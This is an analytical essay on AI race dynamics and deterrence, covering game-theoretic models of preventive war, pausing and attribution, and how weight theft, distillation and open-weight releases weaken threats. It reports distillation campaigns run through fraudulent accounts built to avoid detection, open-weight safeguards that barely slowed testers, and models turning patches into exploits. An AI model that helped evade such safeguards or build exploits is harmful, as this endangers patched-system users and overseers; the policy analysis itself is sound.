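Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what peace would save. Let *M*₁(*t*) be what the rising state can secure by fighting at time *t*, and *M*₂(*t*) what the declining state can secure. *B* is now the total value to be divided, and δ is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

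δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

In the example, the left side is 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63, and the right side is 2 − 1.80 = 0.20.

If the states go on dividing pies indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of victory from one period to the next and *d* is the share of the pie that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth of the pie, a jump of more than about 11 percentage points meets the condition. If the rising state's chance of victory climbed from 10 to 90 per cent in eight steps of ten points, no step would meet it. The speed of the shift therefore matters more than its total size. If war destroyed half the pie, no jump would be large enough, which is one reason to expect nuclear powers to avoid preventive war.

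The problem in Powell's model is different from the poor visibility that Arnold described. Inspections could prevent a false alarm, but in this model a state attacks because it correctly sees that it is about to fall behind and its rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit the lead.

How far the model applies to AI depends on whether AI could shift power that quickly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke preventive war "exceedingly rare". The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would be such a shift. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophes that a race makes more likely, particularly if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that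 a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Powell also assumes that fighting settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially serious for AI because the owner of a bombed data centre can rebuild it, perhaps underground, whereas a conquered country cannot renege on a treaty. An attack that caused only a year's delay would leave the declining state facing the same decision again, with an angrier rival.

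Deterrence can also fail because it costs too much to keep up. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. A government that had to keep outspending a rival on AI indefinitely might reason the same way.

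### The suicide region

Powell's declining state decides whether to attack. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar Tan (2026) examined whether the prospect of a global disaster would stop a state from deploying its own AGI before it is safe.

He compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a state is considering a first strike that would cost it *I*. With probability π the strike disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. If the state waits, it survives and neither gains nor loses, so the strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

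*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 910 if the strike has a 10 per cent chance of working, and 102 if it has a 50 per cent chance. The required prize increases with the damage the enemy could do in return.

In the AI race, π is the chance that the AGI stays under control, and *D* is the damage to each state if it does not. In the simplest case, where the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The state that waits can expect −(1 − π)*D*, because its rival deploys instead and exposes it to the same danger. The expected damage is the same either way, so the choice does not depend on how large *D* is. A state will deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. If *I* is 1, that threshold is 10 when π is 0.1 and 2 when π is 0.5.

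"Suicide region" is Tan's term for the gap between this threshold and the point at which deployment would be worthwhile in its own right. With π = 0.5 and *D* = 100, the region runs from 2 to 102. A larger potential disaster widens it without making anyone more careful. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of global catastrophe, would slow the race by itself.

Fear of disaster can even speed up deployment if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 40 per cent. With *D* = 100, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, more than the outlay of 1. The state would then deploy an AGI, even one with no economic value, to keep its rival from deploying first.

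Tan's result depends heavily on his assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy. With *V* = 50, π = 0.5, *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, deploying first is worth −26 and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −50, so the state deploys. But if both wait, each gets zero, so a state that thought its rival had a better than 48 per cent chance of waiting would do better to wait too. Tan defends his assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to go ahead. In the nuclear case, however, he assumes that an enemy left alone stays peaceful. Much of the contrast between the two cases comes from this difference, since a nuclear power that was sure its enemy was about to launch would also have little reason to hold back.

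He also assumes that the loser cannot retaliate, because AGI would give the winner superiority in every domain. Suppose instead that a successful winner runs some risk of suffering nuclear damage worth 100. A 50 per cent risk raises the prize needed to justify deploying first from 2 to 52, and a 10 per cent risk raises it to 12. Fearon's view that nuclear retaliation would survive AGI therefore restores some of the deterrence that Tan found missing. But the loser must also be willing to use its weapons. A government that had lost a technological race but had not been attacked would invite its own destruction by launching them, so the risk to the winner might be small even if every missile worked.

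A surviving arsenal would more plausibly stop the winner from taking everything. In Tan's model, if the loser gets a share *S* of the prize, the threshold for deploying first becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). With π = 0.5, increasing the loser's share from zero to 40 per cent raises the threshold from 2*I* to 10*I*. If the two sides split the prize equally, no prize is large enough to make deploying first worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of an AGI race could dominate the losers completely.

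Tan recommends that states agree in advance to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 49.5 per cent of it to eliminate the suicide region. This treaty faces Powell's problem, because a state that had gained total dominance could keep the whole prize. Tan also recommends that developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The ideal sum is 2*D*, twice the damage to each state, but he admits that nobody could post that much if the damage were global ruin.

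Inspections have mixed effects in Tan's analysis. Reliable evidence that a rival is years from AGI lets the leader slow down and work on safety. Evidence that the leader is about to reach AGI could push the laggard to deploy an unsafe system before it loses permanently.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Arguments for racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, illustrate it with scores. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. In the only equilibrium both states race, although both would do better if neither did.

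*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better described as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state would rather hold back alongside its rival than race alone, but it would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the scores above turns the earlier game into a trust dilemma, which has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race.

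In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival convinced that a government will hold back still has a reason to race, so the government needs threats or rewards that change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, a rival convinced of this has a reason to hold back too. Reassurance can then produce restraint that threats cannot, and a threat that looks like preparation for a race could make the rival more likely to race.

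Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. A peaceful equilibrium does exist in that case, but a state with a mild preference needs to be very sure that its rival will hold back before it risks doing so itself. Tan's suicide region also fits their definition of a trust dilemma, because deploying AGI there has a negative payoff and both states would prefer that neither did it.

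### A game in which states can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a game in which either kind of dilemma can arise (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled.

Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If anyone loses control, both states suffer a cost of *C*. A state's expected payoff is

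P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the chance that its own superintelligence would be safe and *r* the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race.

The chance of winning depends on how far ahead a state is, on how uncertain the technology is, and on whether its rival is pausing. With low uncertainty and two evenly matched states, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the formula gives these payoffs:

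| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| The state pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When losing control is only as bad as a safe win is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual pause becomes stable at about *C* = 1.6, and at *C* = 4 the game is a trust dilemma. Above about *C* = 8.9, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does.

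Between those two values, the trust a state needs falls sharply as *C* rises. At *C* = 2 it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same, while at *C* = 4 a likelihood of 31 per cent is enough. Fear of losing control and confidence in the rival can therefore partly substitute for each other.

A smaller prize for the winner also makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

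An uneven race can produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard does not. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. At *C* = 2, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It will join the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. A strong lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard harder to dissuade.

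The game favours pausing by assuming that one of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both pause, and that it is perfectly safe after a pause. A real moratorium might end without superintelligence, or with a system that was only somewhat safer. The 15 per cent risk is a rough figure from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. With a 5 per cent risk, evenly matched states would need a *C* of about 2.9 to make a mutual pause stable.

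Roussel and colleagues think governments are raising their estimates of *C*, and cite open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not whether leaders in Washington or Beijing put *C* at 1 or at 4, and the choice between racing and pausing depends on that.

### Attackers who hide behind one another

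The models described so far assume that everyone knows who did what. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a country that several others might attack and that has only imperfect evidence of who is responsible. It wants to punish the attacker but is worse off if it punishes the wrong country, so it retaliates only when it is sufficiently sure who attacked.

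As in the earlier deterrence formula, the gap between *c* and *e* restrains an attacker, but that gap now depends on what other countries do. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect whenever something goes wrong, so the others come under less suspicion and also attack more often. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea's record made it easy to blame, and according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disguise an attack on the opening ceremony.

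A country can weaken deterrence by becoming better at detecting attacks. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. At first it misses a third of the attacks by each country. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough that attacks that look Saudi came from Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Because there are now more Saudi attacks, Iran also becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli. It stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

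Better evidence can also make an attack more likely. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. If they find it in an attack, they can be certain North Korea was responsible, but if they don't, they have more reason to doubt it, even if the attack came from a North Korean server, and so less reason to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, this discovery raises the probability of an attack from 25 to 33 per cent.

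Other improvements always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance should be tougher on the adversaries that respond most to threats or are easiest to identify, but it may do better to retaliate less when the clues are ambiguous. Wolitzky told MIT News that focusing on the most likely culprits "could be a big mistake."

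These results suggest that AI could weaken deterrence even if it did nothing to help hackers conceal themselves. If cheap models let more states and criminal groups carry out sophisticated intrusions, defenders would have more suspects for each attack and less reason to suspect any one of them. Attackers who use the same open-weight model may also leave similar traces. AI that helps defenders detect intrusions could weaken deterrence further if it found many attacks without revealing who was responsible. Investment in identifying attackers would therefore need to keep pace with investment in detecting attacks.

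MAIM has a similar weakness. A state that publicly threatened to sabotage its rivals' AI projects would be the first suspect after any unexplained failure, which would make it easier for other saboteurs to avoid suspicion. The victim might then retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

Baliga and colleagues assume that the victim would be willing to retaliate if it knew whom to punish, so their model cannot show whether the victim's threats are believable. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) let the defender send signals about its ability to retaliate, but the attacker cannot check these signals. They found that the signals deter attacks in some equilibria but not in all.

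### Where the models disagree

Tan's model and the moratorium game by Roussel and colleagues both assume that a loss of control would harm everyone, but the size of the disaster is decisive in the moratorium game and irrelevant in Tan's model. Tan's state gains nothing by waiting, because its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. In the evenly matched moratorium game, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely. Which model fits better depends on how close the race is to its end. With years to go, a pause could give time for safety research, and the rival might still join it. In the last weeks before deployment, Tan's assumptions become more realistic. Tan makes a similar point about a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when states choose before the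 race begins.

The models agree more closely about the effect of the prize's size. If the winner takes everything, a preventive attack becomes more attractive in Powell's model, the threshold for reckless deployment falls in Tan's, and a pause requires more fear in the moratorium game. Officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world therefore have reason to act dangerously, even if they are wrong.

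All these models also treat a state as a single player with one set of interests. Powell shows that without this assumption, leaders may choose to fight if winning would help their faction stay in office, even though the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A government that had good reason to pause might still race if its leaders expected to lose office for falling behind.

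## Whether a threat survives when the capability can be copied

The formal models assume that a state that falls behind has to catch up by its own efforts. With AI, the state can also copy what the leader has built, so some of the leader's threats may work only until the copying is finished.

### What a rival can copy and what it must supply

A rival that steals a model's weights gets everything the model has learned, including abilities the developer withholds from ordinary customers. Theft is also the quickest way to match an unreleased model. In the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) described five levels of protection against theft. They thought developers would probably need government help to reach the highest, which should withstand most priority operations by the most capable states. A thief still needs chips and power to run the model, and skilled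 researchers if it wants to build a better one.

Distillation copies less, because the student model learns only from the teacher's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026, says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run. Whoever distills the model needs continuing access to the teacher and chips to train the student.

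Once a developer releases a model's weights to everyone, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban abusers or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, says this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous abilities. The built-in safeguards of the two Chinese models it tested barely slowed the testers.

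Even a free model needs hardware to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of a leading AI chip, so a single copy needs a server with many chips. Serving the public takes far more hardware. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

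A rival can also discover the same methods independently. It then learns from the leader only that the capability is possible, and must supply its own researchers, data and compute. Hiring the leader's researchers gives a rival more than that, because they know which methods worked and which failed, but the rival must still pay to train the model. Security at the leader's data centre cannot prevent independent discovery, and democracies have limited power to stop people from changing jobs.

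Copied weights bring a state that is short of chips much closer to a dangerous hacking tool than to superintelligence, because hacking takes far less compute. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Ten thousand attempts would cost less than half a million dollars, which any government and many criminal groups could afford. The intelligence recursion that worries Hendrycks and colleagues would need thousands of copies of a top model working day and night, plus compute for the experiments those copies would run.

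### How far behind the copiers are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the first closed model that scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases. This measure does not separate copying from independent development, because a score does not show how a developer achieved it.

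The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single measure of general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's personal page, makes the same comparison with a different index. UK AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated company networks. One of these networks takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* adds a later estimate for hacking and one for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

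| Source and date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General (GLM-5.2 only) | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the American closed-model developer Anthropic, concluded in *Import AI 465* that the controllable frontier and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" were drawing together. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a different method, so it does not show that the gap has widened again, but it gives little reason to think the gap is about to vanish.

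Measuring the lag in months can also understate how far ahead the leaders are. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were behind by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but they came out more than eight months apart. The lag is the time since someone first reached the copier's present level. The leader may have made a large advance since then, so the copier may need longer than the lag to catch up.

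In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones did not predict whether they would match these gains. A test of Kimi K3 that summer suggests that they were not about to. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test attack on a network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten tries, but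 the network had no active defenders, so this shows little more than that K3 could attack a small, badly protected company.

These figures are also a rough guide to the American lead over China, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed about five months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only as a service, scored slightly lower than K2.6, so there was no obvious sign that Chinese developers were withholding a much better closed model. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, wide enough to include both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. UK AISI and CAISI compare trends in the two countries' hacking ability and find China consistently behind, but do not convert the difference into months.

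The true lead is probably longer than these estimates. They measure from a model's release, and the company may have been using the model internally for months by then. Public tests may also understate the lead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared them with private tests that developers cannot prepare for and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often access Chinese models through outside companies that may run them badly.

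### The argument over distillation

American companies and officials say that much of China's recent AI progress comes from distillation, which means training models on the outputs of other models. If so, the companies could lengthen China's lag by guarding their models' outputs, but this would achieve much less if Chinese developers are mostly making their own discoveries.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes the most detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included internet addresses, payment methods shared between accounts, and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude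 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is fairly specific evidence that people connected with the three companies used Claude heavily, though outsiders cannot inspect the records. It does not show how much of the resulting models' ability came from Claude. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because it supports chip export controls and argued that the campaigns made China's progress look like proof that the controls had failed.

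The dispute became political in July 2026, after K3 appeared. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's newest model, Fable. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, but he gave no evidence for either claim in his statement.

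Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. His objection about the timing is good but weaker than it looks. Fable already had a score in the data that yaroslavvb collected on 17 June, so at least some outsiders had access to it four weeks before K3's launch. Developers also use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training, which take less time than the earlier ones. Even if Moonshot never used Fable, it could have learned from the older Claude models named in the February accusation.

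Other experts Shen quotes objected that copyright does not protect a model's output, so using it could not be intellectual property theft. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese government had earlier called such accusations groundless.

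Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest some copying. First, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. K3 could have picked this up from Claude's writing on the public internet, so it doesn't prove a deliberate copying campaign. Second, K3's performance is uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, which leaves few such answers to learn from. But hacking may just be harder to catch up in. If the filters are the reason, a company can keep a dangerous ability out of distilled copies by stopping its model from displaying it, but this wouldn't protect against someone who stole the weights.

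VOA reports further accusations in September. Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. According to The Straits Times' account of the review, firms and universities use American models to make training data, and the government encourages this to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents are better evidence that distillation is common in China than the companies' accusations are, but they mostly concern small, specialised models, so they don't show how much distillation contributed to K3.

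For flagship models, compute may matter more than copied answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented computing power would hinder the large training runs needed for new ones. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) expected the interval between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

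The United States has also tried to deter distillation with a threat. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amounted to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not blacklisted any company for distillation by mid-October. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting against theft but would make no firm commitment. The two governments did not agree on when distillation counted as theft, so it was unclear what a Chinese company would have to stop doing to avoid sanctions. Anthropic relied more on denial and changed its service to make the model's reasoning harder to extract.

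### Withholding a capability

Suppose a government threatens to deny a rival access to a new model unless the rival changes some policy. Let *L* be the number of months the rival would need to build an equivalent by itself, *G* the number it needs to obtain a copy, and *T* the number before the loss of access starts to hurt. The pressure lasts for

min(*L*, *G*) − *T*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. With *L* = 18, *G* = 6 and *T* = 3, it lasts three months instead of the 15 it would last without copying. The table shows how the result varies, still with *L* = 18, when the lag takes values from the range that UK AISI has measured:

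| Months until the rival has a copy (*G*) | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| No copying | 17 | 15 | 12 |

A government could hardly negotiate a change in another country's foreign policy in one month, or even four. If someone steals the weights on the first day, *G* is close to zero and the threat has no time to work.

The leader can gain time by keeping the model secret for a while, since nobody can distil a model they cannot use. Five months of secrecy before release would raise *G* from 7 to 12 and, with *T* = 3, extend the pressure from four months to nine. But the rival has to know the model exists before being without it can influence any decision, and the rival's spies would then know what to look for.

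A leader that keeps improving can renew the threat with each new model. By the time the rival has copied one model, the leader has a better one, so the rival is always *G* months behind. The harm from this lag depends on how much AI improved in those months. A six-month lag would have mattered little when progress was slow, but in April 2026 it meant lacking the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview. Withholding can therefore keep a rival at a disadvantage, but it rarely forces the rival to choose at a single moment between giving in and losing everything.

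### Destroying a project

Copying also weakens the threat to destroy a rival's AI project, though this depends on who the rival is. Suppose saboteurs erase the model of a country six months behind the leader. If open-weight models are also six months behind, the country can download a replacement of about the same quality and lose little except its own engineers' improvements. The threat of such an attack would therefore give it little reason to abandon its project.

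The leader cannot download a replacement for the best model, because nobody else has one. It can restore its own backups, including saved versions of a model still in training. But if the attackers found and corrupted those too, the leader would fall back to the best publicly available models and lose several months' work. This somewhat helps MAIM, whose main target is whoever is about to reach superintelligence first, because sabotaging software affects that state most and its followers least.

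Destroying chips does more lasting damage than destroying a model. Suppose a rival needs two years to replace a wrecked data centre. With a spare copy of the weights and a few servers, it could keep using its current model, but it could not train the next one. A state that wanted its threat to survive copying would therefore have to aim at hardware, and possibly at data centres abroad where the rival could rent computing power. These are the most escalatory targets on the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues described. Because mild sabotage has little effect on a model that has been copied, a determined attacker is more likely to turn to violent forms.

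### Retaliating with a capability

A state that wants to retaliate with AI benefits from copying its model, because an enemy then cannot disarm it by striking its main data centre. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines for the same reason. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the model at any one site. A model kept at a single site survives 10 per cent of the time. If it is copied to 20 sites and each strike succeeds or fails independently, at least one copy survives 88 per cent of the time. Twenty copies of a file cost almost nothing, whereas 20 missile submarines would strain the richest country's budget.

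The surviving copy needs chips to run, but it may not need many for a cyberattack, since a single attempt costs tens of dollars. A small data centre in an unremarkable building could support a serious campaign. Access to targets is harder to preserve, because the enemy will have searched its own networks for unpatched flaws and intruders before attacking.

Copying also helps the other side prepare. If it has the same model, it can run the model against its own systems and fix the weaknesses it finds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Even if a government's ability to retaliate is very likely to survive an attack, the retaliation can therefore do less damage each month as defenders catch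 up. A government that relies on this threat has to keep the model up to date as well as protect it from attack.

### Punishing hostile use

When only two or three countries could mount a sophisticated cyberattack, its sophistication helped identify who was responsible. An open-weight model that can do the same work removes that clue and adds suspects. In the formal model of deterrence by Baliga and colleagues, this discourages retaliation.

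Suppose all suspects in an attack are equally likely to be guilty until the victim finds evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if country A made the attack as if any other suspect did. With two suspects, the victim can be 90 per cent sure that A is guilty. If copying the capability raises the number of suspects to six, the victim's confidence falls to 9/14, or about 64 per cent. If it needs to be 75 per cent sure before it retaliates, the same evidence is no longer enough. Country A knows this too, so it can attack with less fear of punishment.

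Few groups have enough compute to run the largest campaigns, which limits the number of suspects. Many groups could make a few hundred attempts with an open-weight model, but attacking thousands of organisations at once, with a model that few servers can run, would leave traces in chip purchases, power use or rented computing. Copying therefore makes small and medium attacks harder to punish than the very large ones that governments fear most.

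Copying also raises the question of whether to blame the developer. If criminals attacked a hospital with a Chinese open-weight model, the victim's government could threaten the company that published it, or the state that let it do so. Such a threat might make developers more careful with future models. But it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, and carrying it out against the state would punish that state for something it may not have ordered.

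### Showing a weapon without spoiling it

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but a cyberweapon often has to stay secret to be useful. It usually depends on a flaw in the target's software, which the target can find and repair if a state demonstrates the weapon.

Green and Long (2020) studied this dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?*, drawing on the Cold War competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argue that a state weighs the political benefit of revealing a secret capability against the military advantage it would lose. The size of that loss depends mainly on how unique the capability is and how the adversary is likely to respond. A state with several ways into the same network can reveal one and still use the others. If it has only one, and the target could close it quickly, it will probably keep the secret. Governments are therefore most willing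 to reveal the capabilities whose loss would matter least, while those that might decide a war stay secret and so don't deter anyone beforehand.

A general ability to find new flaws seems to avoid this problem. A state could demonstrate the ability on one piece of software, let the owner repair it, and leave its rival wondering what else it had found. In Green and Long's terms, no single flaw would be unique any longer. Published test results can partly demonstrate the ability too. UK AISI and CAISI announced that the best American models could take full control in about half of their Chrome tests, and no government had to give up a secret flaw to prove it.

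But the tests used already known flaws and networks without defenders, so a rival that trusts its own security staff might not be much impressed. To show that the ability works against the rival government's systems, someone would have to break into one, and the original dilemma would return.

Revealing a software flaw has also become more dangerous to people other than the intended target. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and target users who have not yet installed it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the model's eight complete attacks on Windows took less than six hours. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox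 patches into working attacks before the patches reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. The tests differed, but an ability shown by a restricted American model in the spring was available to anyone by the autumn. A government that reveals a flaw to frighten a rival may now expose hospitals at home and in allied countries first, if they are slow to update.

The general ability also gives only a temporary escape from the dilemma, because a rival that copies the flaw-finding model can use it to repair its own software. The state cannot assume that it alone knows about the flaws it is saving. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that a person who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one who has. If defenders independently find and repair a tenth of a secret stock each month, 53 per cent of it is left after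 six months. If AI raises the rate to three-tenths, only 12 per cent is left. A state could replace the losses as long as its model found flaws that its rival's model missed, so the threat would depend on staying ahead of the copiers rather than on the flaws already saved.

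## What states have threatened and done

By late 2026, the United States, Britain and NATO had warned that they might respond to serious cyberattacks, in words broad enough to cover attacks that use AI. China had promised in general terms to retaliate if attacked. But there is no public record of any of the four threatening to attack another state's AI development.

### Declared policy

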